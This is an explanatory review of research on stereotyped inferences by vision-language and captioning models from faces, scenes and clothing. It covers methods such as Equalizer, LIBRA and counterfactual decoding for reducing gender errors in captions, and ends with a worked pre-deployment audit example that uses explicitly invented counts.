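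The newer Gemma 4 refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the time, which is reasonable because a stranger's politics can't be determined from a photograph.

### The same photograph with a different face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully controlled test of whether models infer traits from a person's group. The researchers collected eight photographs each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. An image editor then changed each face to show a man and a woman of each of five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern), keeping the clothes, pose and background, which produced 480 pictures. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, but DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer to every multiple-choice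 question, so most of the results cover the other four.

The first task showed the model two versions of a photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. An unbiased model would choose each group in half of its comparisons. For income, the win rates differed from 50% by an average of 38 to 43 percentage points, so the favoured group usually won about nine times in ten. White men usually won and Black women usually lost. For education, the average difference ranged from 18 points in Llama to 42 in Gemini. For directions, it was 18 to 29 points, and the models favoured women.

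These effects are very large, but much of what they mean depends on the prompt. The models were instructed to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes", so a model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction will look highly biased. As with the faceless workers, a forced choice can also make a tiny preference look nearly certain. The results show that the models have learned these stereotypes and can apply them to faces, but not that they would do so when asked for a caption.

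The second task showed one picture at a time and asked for a salary bracket or education level, based only on appearance. Salary estimates were generally higher for men than for women, by about 13 per cent in one of the study's checks, and usually higher for White people than for others. But the evidence was much weaker than in the paired task. When the researchers resampled the photographs, the average gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four. In the paired task, the gender gap was clearly different from zero in 11 of 12 combinations, and the race gap in 10.

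In the third task, the model also received a short biography and had to recommend a salary as a hiring manager. Each of the 80 portraits for an occupation was paired with each of 50 biographies, making 24,000 cases across six occupations. The paper's main claim is that changing only the face can significantly alter the salary. The evidence is clearest for Llama, whose recommendations differed significantly by race in all six occupations. Gemini's differed by race for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests of race, gender and their combination was significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. The faces may still have influenced GPT-5, because some recommended salaries were extreme, which makes real differences harder to detect.

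The results of the three tasks suggest that the face matters most when a model has to compare people and has nothing else to use. The paired results are more relevant to an employer who asks a model to rank applicants than to a blind user who asks for a description.

Editing a face to change its apparent demographic group can also change other features. *StylisticBias* (2026) found that adding a full beard shifted six models' judgements towards the positive answer in every demographic group tested, by 0.065 to 0.096 on average, while a clean-shaven face made almost no difference. If an editor added beards to Middle Eastern men more often than to others, a face test would mix the effect of race with that of the beard. Chen and colleagues found that facial expressions had changed in about 12 per cent of their pictures, but removing those pictures barely changed the results for approachability.

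The researchers also compared Gemini's salary answers for their edited pictures with its answers for VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothes and backgrounds vary too. They measured how far each group's answers diverged from the overall distribution. For Black people, the divergence was 19.4 with ordinary photographs and 3.9 with edited faces; for Middle Eastern people, it was 25.8 and 2.1. The divergence was smaller with edited faces for every group, although the results for education were mixed. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the difference in salary guesses comes from things other than the face, which a face-only test excludes by design.

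### Models that recognise a group but don't hold back

Both salary tasks asked for a guess and offered no neutral answer. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, included "unknown" as an option, and it was always the correct answer. They adapted BBQ, a set of text questions about stereotypes. In one scenario, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text version mentions the two people, while the image version shows them side by side in a generated picture.

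The benchmark has 12,640 scenarios about age, gender, appearance, income status, race, religion and disability. The researchers matched the two people in each picture on age, gender and race, except when the question was about one of these. Since both people share the same background, the test measures whether a model infers traits from a person's social group and can't detect whether it infers race or income from a room.

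All 23 open models chose "unknown" less often with images than with text, by 29 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 10 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 53 for InternVL3.5-38B. Larger models did better in the Qwen2.5-VL family but not in general. Adding a neutral description of the scene reduced the drop by only about 5 points on average. Models chose "unknown" least often for questions about age and appearance and most often for race and religion. Developers may have trained the models more carefully on race and religion, but the study did not test this.

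A model might also answer "unknown" because it can't tell the two people apart. To check this, the researchers asked seven of the models which person had the relevant attribute, for example which one looked wealthier. Each model was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was almost as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, at 92.6 compared with 93.1 per cent. Yet the smaller model chose "unknown" for only 8 per cent of the stereotype questions, compared with 90 per cent for the larger one. Better recognition therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because the smaller model already recognised the groups.

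The accuracy figures are harder to interpret for attributes that a photograph can't establish, such as income and religion, because the correct answers come from the descriptions the researchers gave the image generator. A score of 86 per cent for income status means that the models largely matched the generator's depiction of a wealthy person. The models scored 85 per cent on religion because the generator had added visible signs such as clothing or headwear. In both cases, the models were already inferring the attribute from stereotypical cues.

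When the models chose a person, they gave the stereotypical answer 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. For images alone, the figure was 72.5 per cent. This rate doesn't measure how often a model chooses a person, so it is useful only alongside the share of "unknown" answers. It also leaves out all questions about income status and covers only 27 per cent of the race scenarios, because the researchers had no stereotype labels for the rest, so the result is stronger for gender and age than for race.

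Models had to guess about the faceless workers, but Melange shows that many models guess even when they don't have to. Its questions still name a role and prompt the model to assign it to somebody, which a caption request does not.

### When the person changes how a model reads the scene

Models can also infer parts of a scene from a person's apparent race. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) found that models relied too heavily on a person's appearance when identifying food, so they could recognise kimchi when an Asian woman was eating it but not when an African man was.

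Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBiaset*, measured the same kind of effect on guesses about location. They took 329 photographs from around the world and used an image editor to add a person of one of seven apparent races without changing the place. They asked seven models where each photograph was taken and counted a guess as correct if it was within 2,500 kilometres. Accuracy fell by 16 to 25 per cent in four general vision-language models and by 33 to 47 per cent in three models built for finding locations.

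Some of that drop is unrelated to race, because a person in the foreground also hides part of the view. For one specialised system, GeoCLIP, accuracy fell from 81.9 to 55.3 per cent. The researchers covered the same area with a blank shape and blurred faces to separate the causes. They attributed about 8.5 of the 26.6 points to the blocked view, 0.7 to accidental changes in the background, 8.4 to the face and 9.0 to the rest of the person, including clothing. Dressing people in clothes associated with their apparent race reduced accuracy further for most groups, including by 15.5 points for Black people.

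Many of the wrong guesses also moved towards the region associated with the added person. This happened in 16 to 24 per cent of the relevant cases in the general models and in more than 28 per cent in the specialised ones. These figures overstate the effect of race by an unknown amount, because some guesses would land in the same region by chance and there is no baseline for how often. The effect was weaker when the photograph contained a landmark, much as models rely less on the scene to infer gender when the person is clearly visible.

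### Accurate guesses and wrong ones

A wrong guess about someone's origin or income stereotypes them, and a correct one can reveal something they chose not to share. Privacy research is mostly about correct guesses. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) lists health, sexual orientation, religious beliefs and political leanings among the attributes that someone might try to infer from personal videos. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) treats flags and religious icons as indirect signals of a person's race or ethnicity, so inferring a person's group from the scene is an intended part of its method. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which combining signals from different images produced increasingly detailed profiles.

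Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, tested how well such profiling works. They collected ten photographs from each of 251 volunteers, who also reported their age, region, income, occupation, health and other traits. In their system, a vision-language model describes the photographs one at a time and in groups of three. A language model then combines the descriptions and asks follow-up questions about anything missing. The system was 10.8 per cent more accurate on average than earlier methods, and 15 per cent more accurate than people at judging abstract traits such as personality. It took about 3.5 minutes per person, while a human took 11.5.

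These results probably overstate the risk from an ordinary photo album. The volunteers had to choose pictures that subtly reflected their traits, and the researchers checked that the pictures and traits matched. Some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own. But unlike the face-editing study and Melange, this study has the volunteers' own reports of their traits. Without such reports, a test can show that a model treats groups differently, but not whether its guess about a particular person is correct.

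*Through Their Eyes* (2025) reports what 17 social media users thought of such inferences from their videos. Nine described models that inferred a location, including one that identified a specific street from its billboards. Guesses about income were less reliable. One participant described a model that recognised Nordic-style furniture and used it to estimate the family's income.

The billboard is direct evidence of where a video was filmed, so a model can identify the street without using any stereotype, and the danger is that a correct answer reveals the location. The furniture is only a contextual cue to income, so relying on it can cause harm whether the guess is right or wrong. If 70 of 100 families with such furniture have high incomes (invented numbers), a model that labels them all "high income" reveals private information about those 70 and misjudges the other 30.

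Making that model more accurate would mean it got fewer families' incomes wrong but revealed more families' actual incomes. A bias test that counts only errors would score this as an improvement. A caption that mentions the pale wooden furniture but not the family's income avoids both harms and still tells a blind listener what is in the room.

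## Methods for reducing reliance on stereotypical cues

Developers can reduce unsupported guesses in captions by changing how a model trains, changing how it picks each word, or processing the finished caption. The best-known method, Equalizer, changes the training. Burns and colleagues designed it to make a model unsure about gender when the person is hidden and confident when the person is visible. Each goal has its own loss, a penalty that training reduces.

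### Equalizer's two losses

For the first requirement, the researchers cover the person in each training photograph:

$$I'=I\odot M$$

Here $M$ is 0 inside COCO's outline of the person and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. They then fill the gap with the image's average colour. The Appearance Confusion Loss applies wherever the annotator wrote "man" or "woman". It adds up the following term over those positions:

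$$\mathcal{C}=\left|\,p(\text{woman}\mid w_{0:t-1},I')-p(\text{man}\mid w_{0:t-1},I')\,\right|$$

Suppose the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.1 when the snowboarder is covered. The confusion term is then 0.5, and training pushes the two probabilities closer together. For every other word in the caption, the usual captioning loss applies to the covered image, so the model still learns to mention the snowboard, without relying on the rider's gender.

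The term is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, so a model that gives "man" and "woman" 0.45 each and "person" 0.1 has no confusion penalty but will still write a gendered word. The model can also shrink the term without changing its preference between the two words. If both probabilities in the snowboard example fall to a tenth of their size, to 0.06 and 0.01, the term drops to 0.05, although "man" is still six times as likely as "woman". This may be one reason Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman" when the person was covered.

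The Confident Loss covers the second requirement and uses the intact photograph. If the annotator wrote "woman", the term is

$$\mathcal{F}^{W}=\frac{p(\text{man}\mid w_{0:t-1},I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid w_{0:t-1},I)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the annotator wrote "man", the fraction is the other way up. With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the term is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. The probability of "person" doesn't appear in the formula, so the model can keep it high at no cost. A heavier penalty on mistakes in gender words, which Burns and colleagues also tried, has the opposite effect because it takes probability away from "person". That model wrote neutral captions for only 10 per cent of women, half as many as the base model.

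The full objective adds both terms to the ordinary captioning loss, $\mathcal{L}^{CE}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}^{AC}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}^{Con}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\mu$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 10. If the probabilities in the two examples came from the same photograph of a woman, the gender word would contribute $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$ from the ordinary loss, $10\times 0.5=5$ from the confusion loss and 0.4 from the confident loss. Most of the loss for that word would therefore come from the covered image. Equalizer needs the outlines only in training and can then caption ordinary photographs without them.

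### Fewer errors and more neutral captions

The table shows what the models wrote for the ordinary test set, as percentages. The two middle rows show versions trained with only one of the new losses.

| Model | Overall error | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.8 | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
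| Confusion loss only | 9.6 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
| Confident loss only | 7.6 | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Equalizer (both) | 7.0 | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Gender error fell from 12.8 to 7.0 per cent overall and from 34.1 to 13.0 per cent for women. About half of the improvement for women came from captions that now named their gender correctly, and the other half from captions that became neutral. The error rate for women also fell among captions that stated a gender, from 42 to 18 per cent, so neutral wording explains only part of the improvement.

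For men, the main change was that neutral words replaced "man" in about 16 per cent of the captions. This was an improvement where the man's gender was hard to see and a loss of information where it was obvious. For one photograph in the paper's supplement, Equalizer wrote "person" although the gender was clear and the heat map peaked in the right place. The more neutral wording may also explain a small drop in METEOR, a score for similarity to human captions, from 25.2 to 24.3.

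The Confident Loss accounted for most of the reduction in errors, and it needs no outlines of people. On snowboard images, using it alone gave an error rate of 3.1 per cent, lower than both the base model and the full Equalizer. The confusion loss alone did not increase the share of correct captions, but it helped more when the scene was a poor guide to gender. On the test with equal numbers of women and men, adding it to the Confident Loss cut the error rate from 10.1 to 8.1 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the base model. When the person was covered, adding it cut the ratio of "man" to "woman" from 3.45 to 1.98.

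Equalizer's results varied by object. In kitchen images, where the true ratio of women to men was 0.95, its captions mentioned women and men equally often, while the base model's ratio was 0.59. In umbrella images, Equalizer's captions gave the wrong gender less often than the base model's, but their ratio of women to men was further from the truth, off by 2.3 instead of 1.1, presumably because Equalizer replaced "man" with "person" more often than it replaced "woman".

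### The words that follow "woman"

Both new losses act only on the gender word, and the rest of the caption is trained as usual. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* found that Equalizer lowered gender error from 12.9 to 7.7 per cent but raised LIC, the leakage-based measure of amplification, from 7.2 to 11.8. The score for human captions was the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from the model's captions. They had gained other words that usually go with the gender the model named, even when the image didn't show those things.

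In one example, the base model described a man and a baby elephant in the water. Equalizer corrected the gender but wrote "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". The increase in LIC for gender was more consistent across encoders than many LIC results were. It was 4.6 points with an LSTM encoder, 5.5 with a BERT encoder tuned on the captions and 3.2 with an untuned one. The same test for skin tone showed no increase.

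Part of the rise in leakage could have occurred without any new stereotyping. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always adds "in a dress" after "woman" and "in a suit" after "man". If it names the wrong gender for 34 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men, a classifier that guesses gender from the clothing words alone will be right 81 per cent of the time on a balanced test. If the errors fall to 13 and 5 per cent, the classifier will be right 91 per cent of the time. Leakage rises because the stereotyped details match the labels more often, even though the model adds them just as it did before. A blind listener would be told the correct gender more often, but would still hear about dresses and suits that aren't in the picture.

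Nair and colleagues used DBAC to try to separate the two directions, guessing gender from objects and adding objects because of gender. On a scale of 100, Equalizer scored 25.5 for guessing gender, slightly lower than the base design's 27.4. For adding objects, the score rose from −43.7 with the base design to −8.9 with Equalizer, still below the level of human captions but much closer to it.

Nair and colleagues compared Equalizer with NIC, not with NIC+, which had the same extra training as Equalizer on photographs of men and women. Some of the change could therefore come from that training. The choice of baseline also matters for Wang and Russakovsky's object-to-gender score, on which Equalizer is level with NIC, at 3.05, but worse than NIC+, at 2.08. The evidence that Equalizer makes the rest of the caption more gendered is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far it weakened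 the link from objects to gender.

### Guided attention

Most image collections don't come with outlines of people. Tang and colleagues developed a training method, guided attention, that can manage without them. It works with models that calculate attention weights, which show how much each region of the image contributes to the next word. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model captions the photograph, and the program saves the attention map for the gender word.
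2. The program blanks out the regions where that map is strongest.
3. The model captions the remaining image. The target caption now has "person" instead of "man" or "woman", and "child" instead of "boy" or "girl".
4. The program adds the losses from the two captions, with a weight of 0.1 on the second, and adjusts the model.

If the model inferred "man" from a laptop, the second step removes the laptop, so the model struggles to produce "a person with a laptop" and the loss is high. If it inferred "man" from the person, the laptop is still visible and the second caption is easier to produce. Training therefore rewards the model for attending to the person. It also trains the model to write "person" when the evidence for gender is missing, whereas Equalizer's confusion loss only encourages equal probabilities for "man" and "woman". However, attending to something no annotator mentioned, such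 as a patch of grass, would increase the loss only slightly.

On the COCO-GB V1 test, where objects appear about equally often with men and women, the error rate for women fell from 25.1 to 16.9 per cent. Adding outlines for 10 per cent of the training images lowered it to 13.1 per cent. The rate for men stayed at about 4 per cent. Unlike Equalizer, the method made gender-neutral captions rarer, especially for men (from 33 to 19 per cent), so the improvement can't be explained by the model avoiding gendered words more often.

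Better attention may not explain much of it either. The share of attention on the person rose only from about 23 to 26 per cent. A simpler version, which used the same outlines to train the attention directly, raised that share to 29 per cent but still gave the wrong gender for 21 per cent of women and doubled the error rate for men.

### Limits on a whole set of predictions

Zhao and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and corrected its output. For each activity or object, they required the predicted share of men to stay close to $b^*$, the share in the training data:

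$$b^*-\gamma\;\le\;\frac{\text{predicted men}}{\text{predicted men}+\text{predicted women}}\;\le\;b^*+\gamma$$

The researchers set the margin $\gamma$ to 0.05. In the example of 100 umbrella photographs, women made up 70 per cent of the data and 85 per cent of the predictions, and the rule would allow between 65 and 75 per cent. To bring predictions within these limits, the researchers used Lagrangian relaxation. The program predicts a label for every image, checks each limit, penalises any pairing that is too common, and predicts again, for up to 100 rounds. The labels predicted with the least confidence change first.

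This procedure needs the whole test set because it adjusts the proportions of men and women across many images. In a photograph of one person, the share of men is 0 or 100 per cent whether or not the label is correct, so a service that receives one photograph at a time cannot use the procedure. The method also assumes that new images have the same mix of people as the training data. Given pictures from a women's snowboarding club, it would relabel some of the women as men to match the training proportions.

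The limits cut average amplification by 47.5 per cent for COCO objects and 40.5 per cent for imSitu activities, with almost no loss of recognition accuracy. For cooking, men's share of the predictions rose from 16 to 20 per cent, still well below the 33 per cent in the training data. Zhao and colleagues tested models that output labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work for captions.

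Matching the proportions also does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. In the umbrella example, the model wrote "woman" for all 50 people whose gender wasn't visible and was wrong about 15 men. To reduce the total number of "woman" labels from 85 to 75, the program has to switch 10 of those 50 labels. If the photographs contain no clues to gender, on average three switches will correct a man's label and seven will mislabel a woman. Amplification falls, but the average number of errors rises from 15 to 19.

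### Rewriting finished captions

A separate program can also edit captions after the model has written them. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, presented one called LIBRA, which they intended to reduce both the guessing of gender from the scene and the stereotyped details that Equalizer had made worse. It learns from human captions that the researchers deliberately spoiled, in two ways:

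- **Swapping the gender word.** A classifier guesses gender from a caption with its gender words masked. If a caption about a woman mentions a tie, the classifier may guess "man". The program then changes "woman" to "man", which produces the mistake that a biased captioning model would make.
- **Changing other words.** A language model, T5, fills in a random 15 per cent of the words again, leaving the gender word alone. The program keeps the new caption only if it makes gender easier to guess by a set margin, for example because a kitchen has appeared in a caption about a woman.

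Half of the 114,568 training captions had only the second change, and half had both. The rewriter receives an altered caption and the photograph, and learns to restore the human original. A fifth of the words in each caption are also blanked out, so that the rewriter has to use the image instead of copying the text. Once trained, it can edit the output of any captioning model, including one whose internals the developer can't access.

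| Captioning model | Gender error before (%) | Gender error after (%) | LIC before | LIC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| SAT | 9.1 | 3.9 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| FC | 10.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Att2in | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| UpDn | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Transformer | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| ClipCap | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
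| GRIT | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine models. On NIC+, it reduced gender error from 14.6 to 5.1 per cent and LIC from 1.4 to 0.4. Equalizer, applied to the same model, reduced gender error to 7.8 per cent but raised LIC to 6.8.

Gender error fell for seven models but rose for OSCAR and GRIT, the two with the lowest error rates before rewriting. After rewriting, every model had an error rate between 3.9 and 5.7 per cent, whatever its rate had been before. This suggests that the rewriter mostly replaces the captioning model's gender prediction with its own. If so, rewriting helps only models that predict gender less accurately than the rewriter does. It would harm more accurate models, which probably include many current vision-language models.

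Hirota and colleagues found that many of OSCAR's new errors involved people whose gender was hardly visible in the photograph. For example, OSCAR had called a distant skateboarder "a man", which matched the label, and LIBRA changed this to "a girl". OSCAR's word was probably a guess based on the skateboard, since more than 90 per cent of the people with skateboards in COCO are men. LIBRA's word was also a guess. Its rewriter was trained on captions that contained gender words, so it had little chance to learn when "person" would be better.

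A lower LIC score doesn't always mean a better description. For a photograph of a man beside an ice cream truck, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing", a word that COCO's annotators use more often for women. This makes the man's gender harder to guess from the caption. The BLEU-4 score fell from 79.6 to 47.5, and Hirota and colleagues argue that scores based on overlap with human captions favour captions that follow the annotators' habits. That is a fair criticism of BLEU-4, but "posing" also implies something about what the man is doing that "standing" does not. LIBRA made a clearer improvement in another caption, where it changed "suit" to "jacket" for a man who isn't wearing a suit.

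As a control, the researchers trained a rewriter on captions with random changes. On OSCAR's captions, this rewriter lowered LIC from 2.4 to 2.0, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.3. The control also raised gender error to 5.6 per cent. Training on deliberately stereotyped captions therefore reduced LIC more than training on the repair of random changes.

### Mixing in a counterfactual at each word

Newer methods change how a vision-language model chooses its words, without retraining it. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's next word for a photograph with the word it would choose if the person belonged to another group. To get the second word, they use portraits with known labels to find a direction in the model's visual features that separates, say, women from men. They then shift the photograph's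 features along that direction, without editing the photograph itself.

The model now has two versions of the image, the original and the shifted one. At each word, the program looks through the middle and later layers of the language model for the one where the two versions disagree most. It takes the word scores from that layer, $z$ for the original and $\hat z$ for the shifted version, and combines them:

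$$p(y_t)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(w_t\,z+\hat w_t\,\hat z\right)$$

The weights $w_t$ and $\hat w_t$ add up to 1 for each word, and the more certain version gets the larger weight. The program also rules out any word whose probability under the original version is less than a tenth of the top word's.

Suppose a model has to choose between "doctor" and "nurse" for a man in a white coat (the numbers are invented). The original image gives "doctor" a probability of 0.8 and "nurse" 0.2, and the version shifted towards "woman" gives 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined probability of "doctor" is 0.62. If the shift were perfect, a photograph of a woman in the same coat would produce the same two versions in reverse and again give 0.62, so gender would no longer affect the answer, although the coat still would.

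In one test, three models chose between pairs of occupations for pictures that differed only in the person's gender. The method reduced the effect of gender by 61 per cent on average. For LLaVA-1.5, the bias score fell from 23.2 to 7.9, and accuracy stayed at about 69 per cent. For Qwen3-VL, the score fell from 15.7 to 4.1, and accuracy dropped from 77.7 to 76.0 per cent. The test used the ten most biased pairs in its collection, so there was a lot of bias to reduce. In a test of racial stereotypes, the models chose which face matched an occupation or another description, and bias fell by 48 per cent on average.

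The third test is closest to captioning. The models described photographs of people in seven occupations, and the difference in stereotyped words between women and men fell by 38 per cent. In a description of a female chief executive, "professionalism" replaced "attractive". But the description of her clothes also changed, from "a brown jacket and a white shirt" to "a pink and white outfit", so at least one description is wrong. Counting stereotyped words would not detect this kind of mistake.

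All three tests concern the link between a person's group and traits such as occupation. None of them measures the choice of gender word, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from writing "man" because of a snowboard, and it might not. If a woman is clearly visible and the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 and "man" 0.05, the one-tenth rule removes "man". But if the rider is hidden and the model gives "man" 0.5 and "woman" 0.1, both words stay in. The shifted version may then favour "woman" on no better evidence, and combining the two guesses does not produce the neutral word "person".

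The method also increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write 128 tokens (words or parts of words) from 5.5 to 7.8 seconds. It needs full access to the model, which customers of a commercial service rarely have. Without that access, they can change only the prompt. Xiao and colleagues found that asking a model to remove the bias from its first answer made the occupation score slightly worse in two of the three models. Asking it to explain possible biases before answering helped more, but reduced accuracy by almost 8 points in Qwen3-VL.

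### Neutral wording as a setting

A company can avoid gender errors by never naming a gender. Whether it should depends on what listeners want and how much a mistake harms them, which no training method can settle. Microsoft leaves the choice to its customers. According to *Image captions (version 4.0)*, its Image Analysis service uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but customers can turn on a setting called gender-neutral-caption, which replaces all four words with "person". The example caption "a man pointing at a screen" would become "a person pointing at a screen".

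The service returns a confidence score with each caption, 0.49 in this example, but the score covers the whole sentence. It doesn't show whether the doubtful part is the man, the pointing or the screen, so a customer can't use it to keep "man" only where the evidence is good. The setting removes the word from the captions of clear and unclear photographs alike.

Microsoft's documentation still offered the setting in February 2026, but Microsoft will retire the Image Analysis interface on September 25, 2028, after which requests to it will fail. Microsoft is supporting existing customers until then and telling them to plan a move to an alternative. In its *Overview* of automatic alt text, Microsoft acknowledges that captions can in rare cases call a man "woman" or a grown woman "girl", and therefore recommends the version with neutral captions.

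Replacing four nouns doesn't remove every gendered word. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user posting as mm reported that Microsoft's captions still contained gendered pronouns, as in "a person with her eyes closed". Microsoft may have fixed this since, but "her" conveys the same guess about gender as "woman", so pronouns need replacing too. So do words such as "bride", "waitress" and "businessman".

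A longer list of gender words to replace would still leave the rest of the caption unchanged. If a model writes "a man in a suit and tie" for someone who is wearing neither, the setting turns this into "a person in a suit and tie". The listener still hears two details that may have come from the model's guess about gender, and can easily infer "man" from them. Because LIC ignores gender words, replacing them with "person" would hardly change a model's score. The high leakage that researchers found in captioning models shows how much information about gender can remain in neutralised captions.

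Replacing gendered words with neutral ones can also remove information that was not in doubt. "A man handing a woman an umbrella" becomes "a person handing a person an umbrella", which makes a second sentence about either of them hard to follow. A five-year-old boy becomes a "person", although his age may be obvious and useful to the listener. Tang and colleagues kept the age information in their training captions by changing "boy" to "child".

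The setting also doesn't change the model, which may still associate snowboards with men. That association can affect search results and any other output that bypasses the filter. Teaching a model to write "person" when it lacks evidence of gender is a better solution, because the model can still write "woman" when a woman is in plain view. Equalizer and guided attention were attempts to teach this, but both models still named the wrong gender for more than one woman in ten. A complete word filter is cruder but more dependable for a service that has to avoid misgendering people today.

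## How to audit a vision-language system before deployment

A company about to launch a service that describes photographs to blind users can't tell from published error rates how often its own captions will get gender wrong. Researchers measured those rates with different prompts and photographs, usually without the instructions and filters that a commercial service adds, so the company has to test the finished service. The audit described here is a worked example with invented results.

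The company first has to decide what counts as a good caption. It might want the service to name perceived gender when the person's appearance shows it, use a neutral word when it doesn't, and mention no one when the scene has no people in it. A company that never wants to name gender could use the same photographs and count every gendered word as a failure.

### A grid of scenes and people

The test uses male-typed scenes (such as a ski slope or a building site), female-typed scenes (a hair salon or a nursery) and neutral scenes (a bus stop or a park bench). Each type appears with a visible woman, a visible man, a person whose gender is hidden, and nobody, which makes 12 combinations.

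If the service mislabels visible women more often on ski slopes than at bus stops, the scene is probably overriding the direct evidence. The photographs of hidden people show what the service writes when it has little evidence besides the scene. The empty scenes show whether a ski slope alone makes it mention a man who isn't there. These comparisons work only if the people are about equally large, close and well lit in every scene. Ideally, the same people pose in all of them.

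Intuition is unreliable for grouping scenes by gender. Kitchen photos in COCO, for example, show slightly more men than women. An auditor should record both whom people expect to see in a scene and who appears in it in a large photo collection, since a model's captions may reflect either.

Ordinary test collections can't replace the grid, because the scene and the person's gender are correlated in them. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess a photograph's gender label from one kind of information at a time. The samples had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time. Using only a list of the objects in the picture, the classifiers were right 71 to 81 per cent of the time in four widely used collections. Using only the background, with the person blacked out, they were right 58 to 66 per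 cent of the time.

The researchers then asked six vision-language models questions such as whether the person could become a teacher, and compared how often they answered "yes" for men and for women. Slightly blurring the background of COCO photographs changed this gap by 166 per cent for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed the same model's gap by 20 per cent on average. These changes are relative, so a gap of 2 points that grew by 166 per cent would be only about 5 points. But they show that a bias score from ordinary photographs partly measures the model's response to the scene. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing such sensitivity tests alongside the score, and an auditor can run one by repeating part of the grid with blurred backgrounds.

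For each caption, the auditor records whether it uses a female word, a male word, only neutral words, or no word for a person. Merging these categories loses information. Xiang and colleagues counted captions without a gendered word as correct, which suits a study of gender errors, but under that rule a service that always wrote "person" would get a perfect score. They also counted a caption that mentioned both genders as an error, because each photograph showed one person. A program can do most of the sorting with a word list, but someone should check a sample by hand, because a caption like "A woman's handbag on a chair" contains a gendered word but describes nobody.

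### What an overall error rate hides

Suppose the company tests 600 photographs per cell and gets these counts:

| Scene | Person | Female word | Male word | Neutral word | No person mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | Visible woman | 438 | 72 | 90 | 0 |
| Male-typed | Visible man | 3 | 552 | 45 | 0 |
| Male-typed | Gender hidden | 0 | 210 | 390 | 0 |
| Male-typed | Nobody | 0 | 12 | 6 | 582 |
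| Neutral | Visible woman | 531 | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| Neutral | Visible man | 6 | 540 | 54 | 0 |
| Neutral | Gender hidden | 6 | 60 | 534 | 0 |
| Neutral | Nobody | 0 | 3 | 3 | 594 |
| Female-typed | Visible woman | 549 | 3 | 48 | 0 |
| Female-typed | Visible man | 15 | 519 | 66 | 0 |
| Female-typed | Gender hidden | 30 | 36 | 534 | 0 |
| Female-typed | Nobody | 3 | 3 | 6 | 588 |

The service named the wrong gender for 108 of the 3,600 visible people, an error rate of 3 per cent. Two-thirds of those errors involved women in male-typed scenes. The service got 12 per cent of these women wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent of men in the same scenes. Reporting women and men separately helps only partly, because the rate for all women is 4.7 per cent, well below the rate for women in male-typed scenes.

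A test on ordinary uploads would make the problem even harder to see. If women in male-typed scenes made up 2 per cent of the visible people in users' photographs, and the error rate for everyone else stayed at its average of 1.2 per cent, the overall rate would be 1.4 per cent. A blind woman who belongs to a snowboarding club would still hear the wrong word for about one in eight photographs of her female friends snowboarding.

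The neutral captions are uneven too. In male-typed scenes, the service wrote "person" for 15 per cent of visible women and 7.5 per cent of visible men. These captions misgendered no one, but they gave listeners less information about the women.

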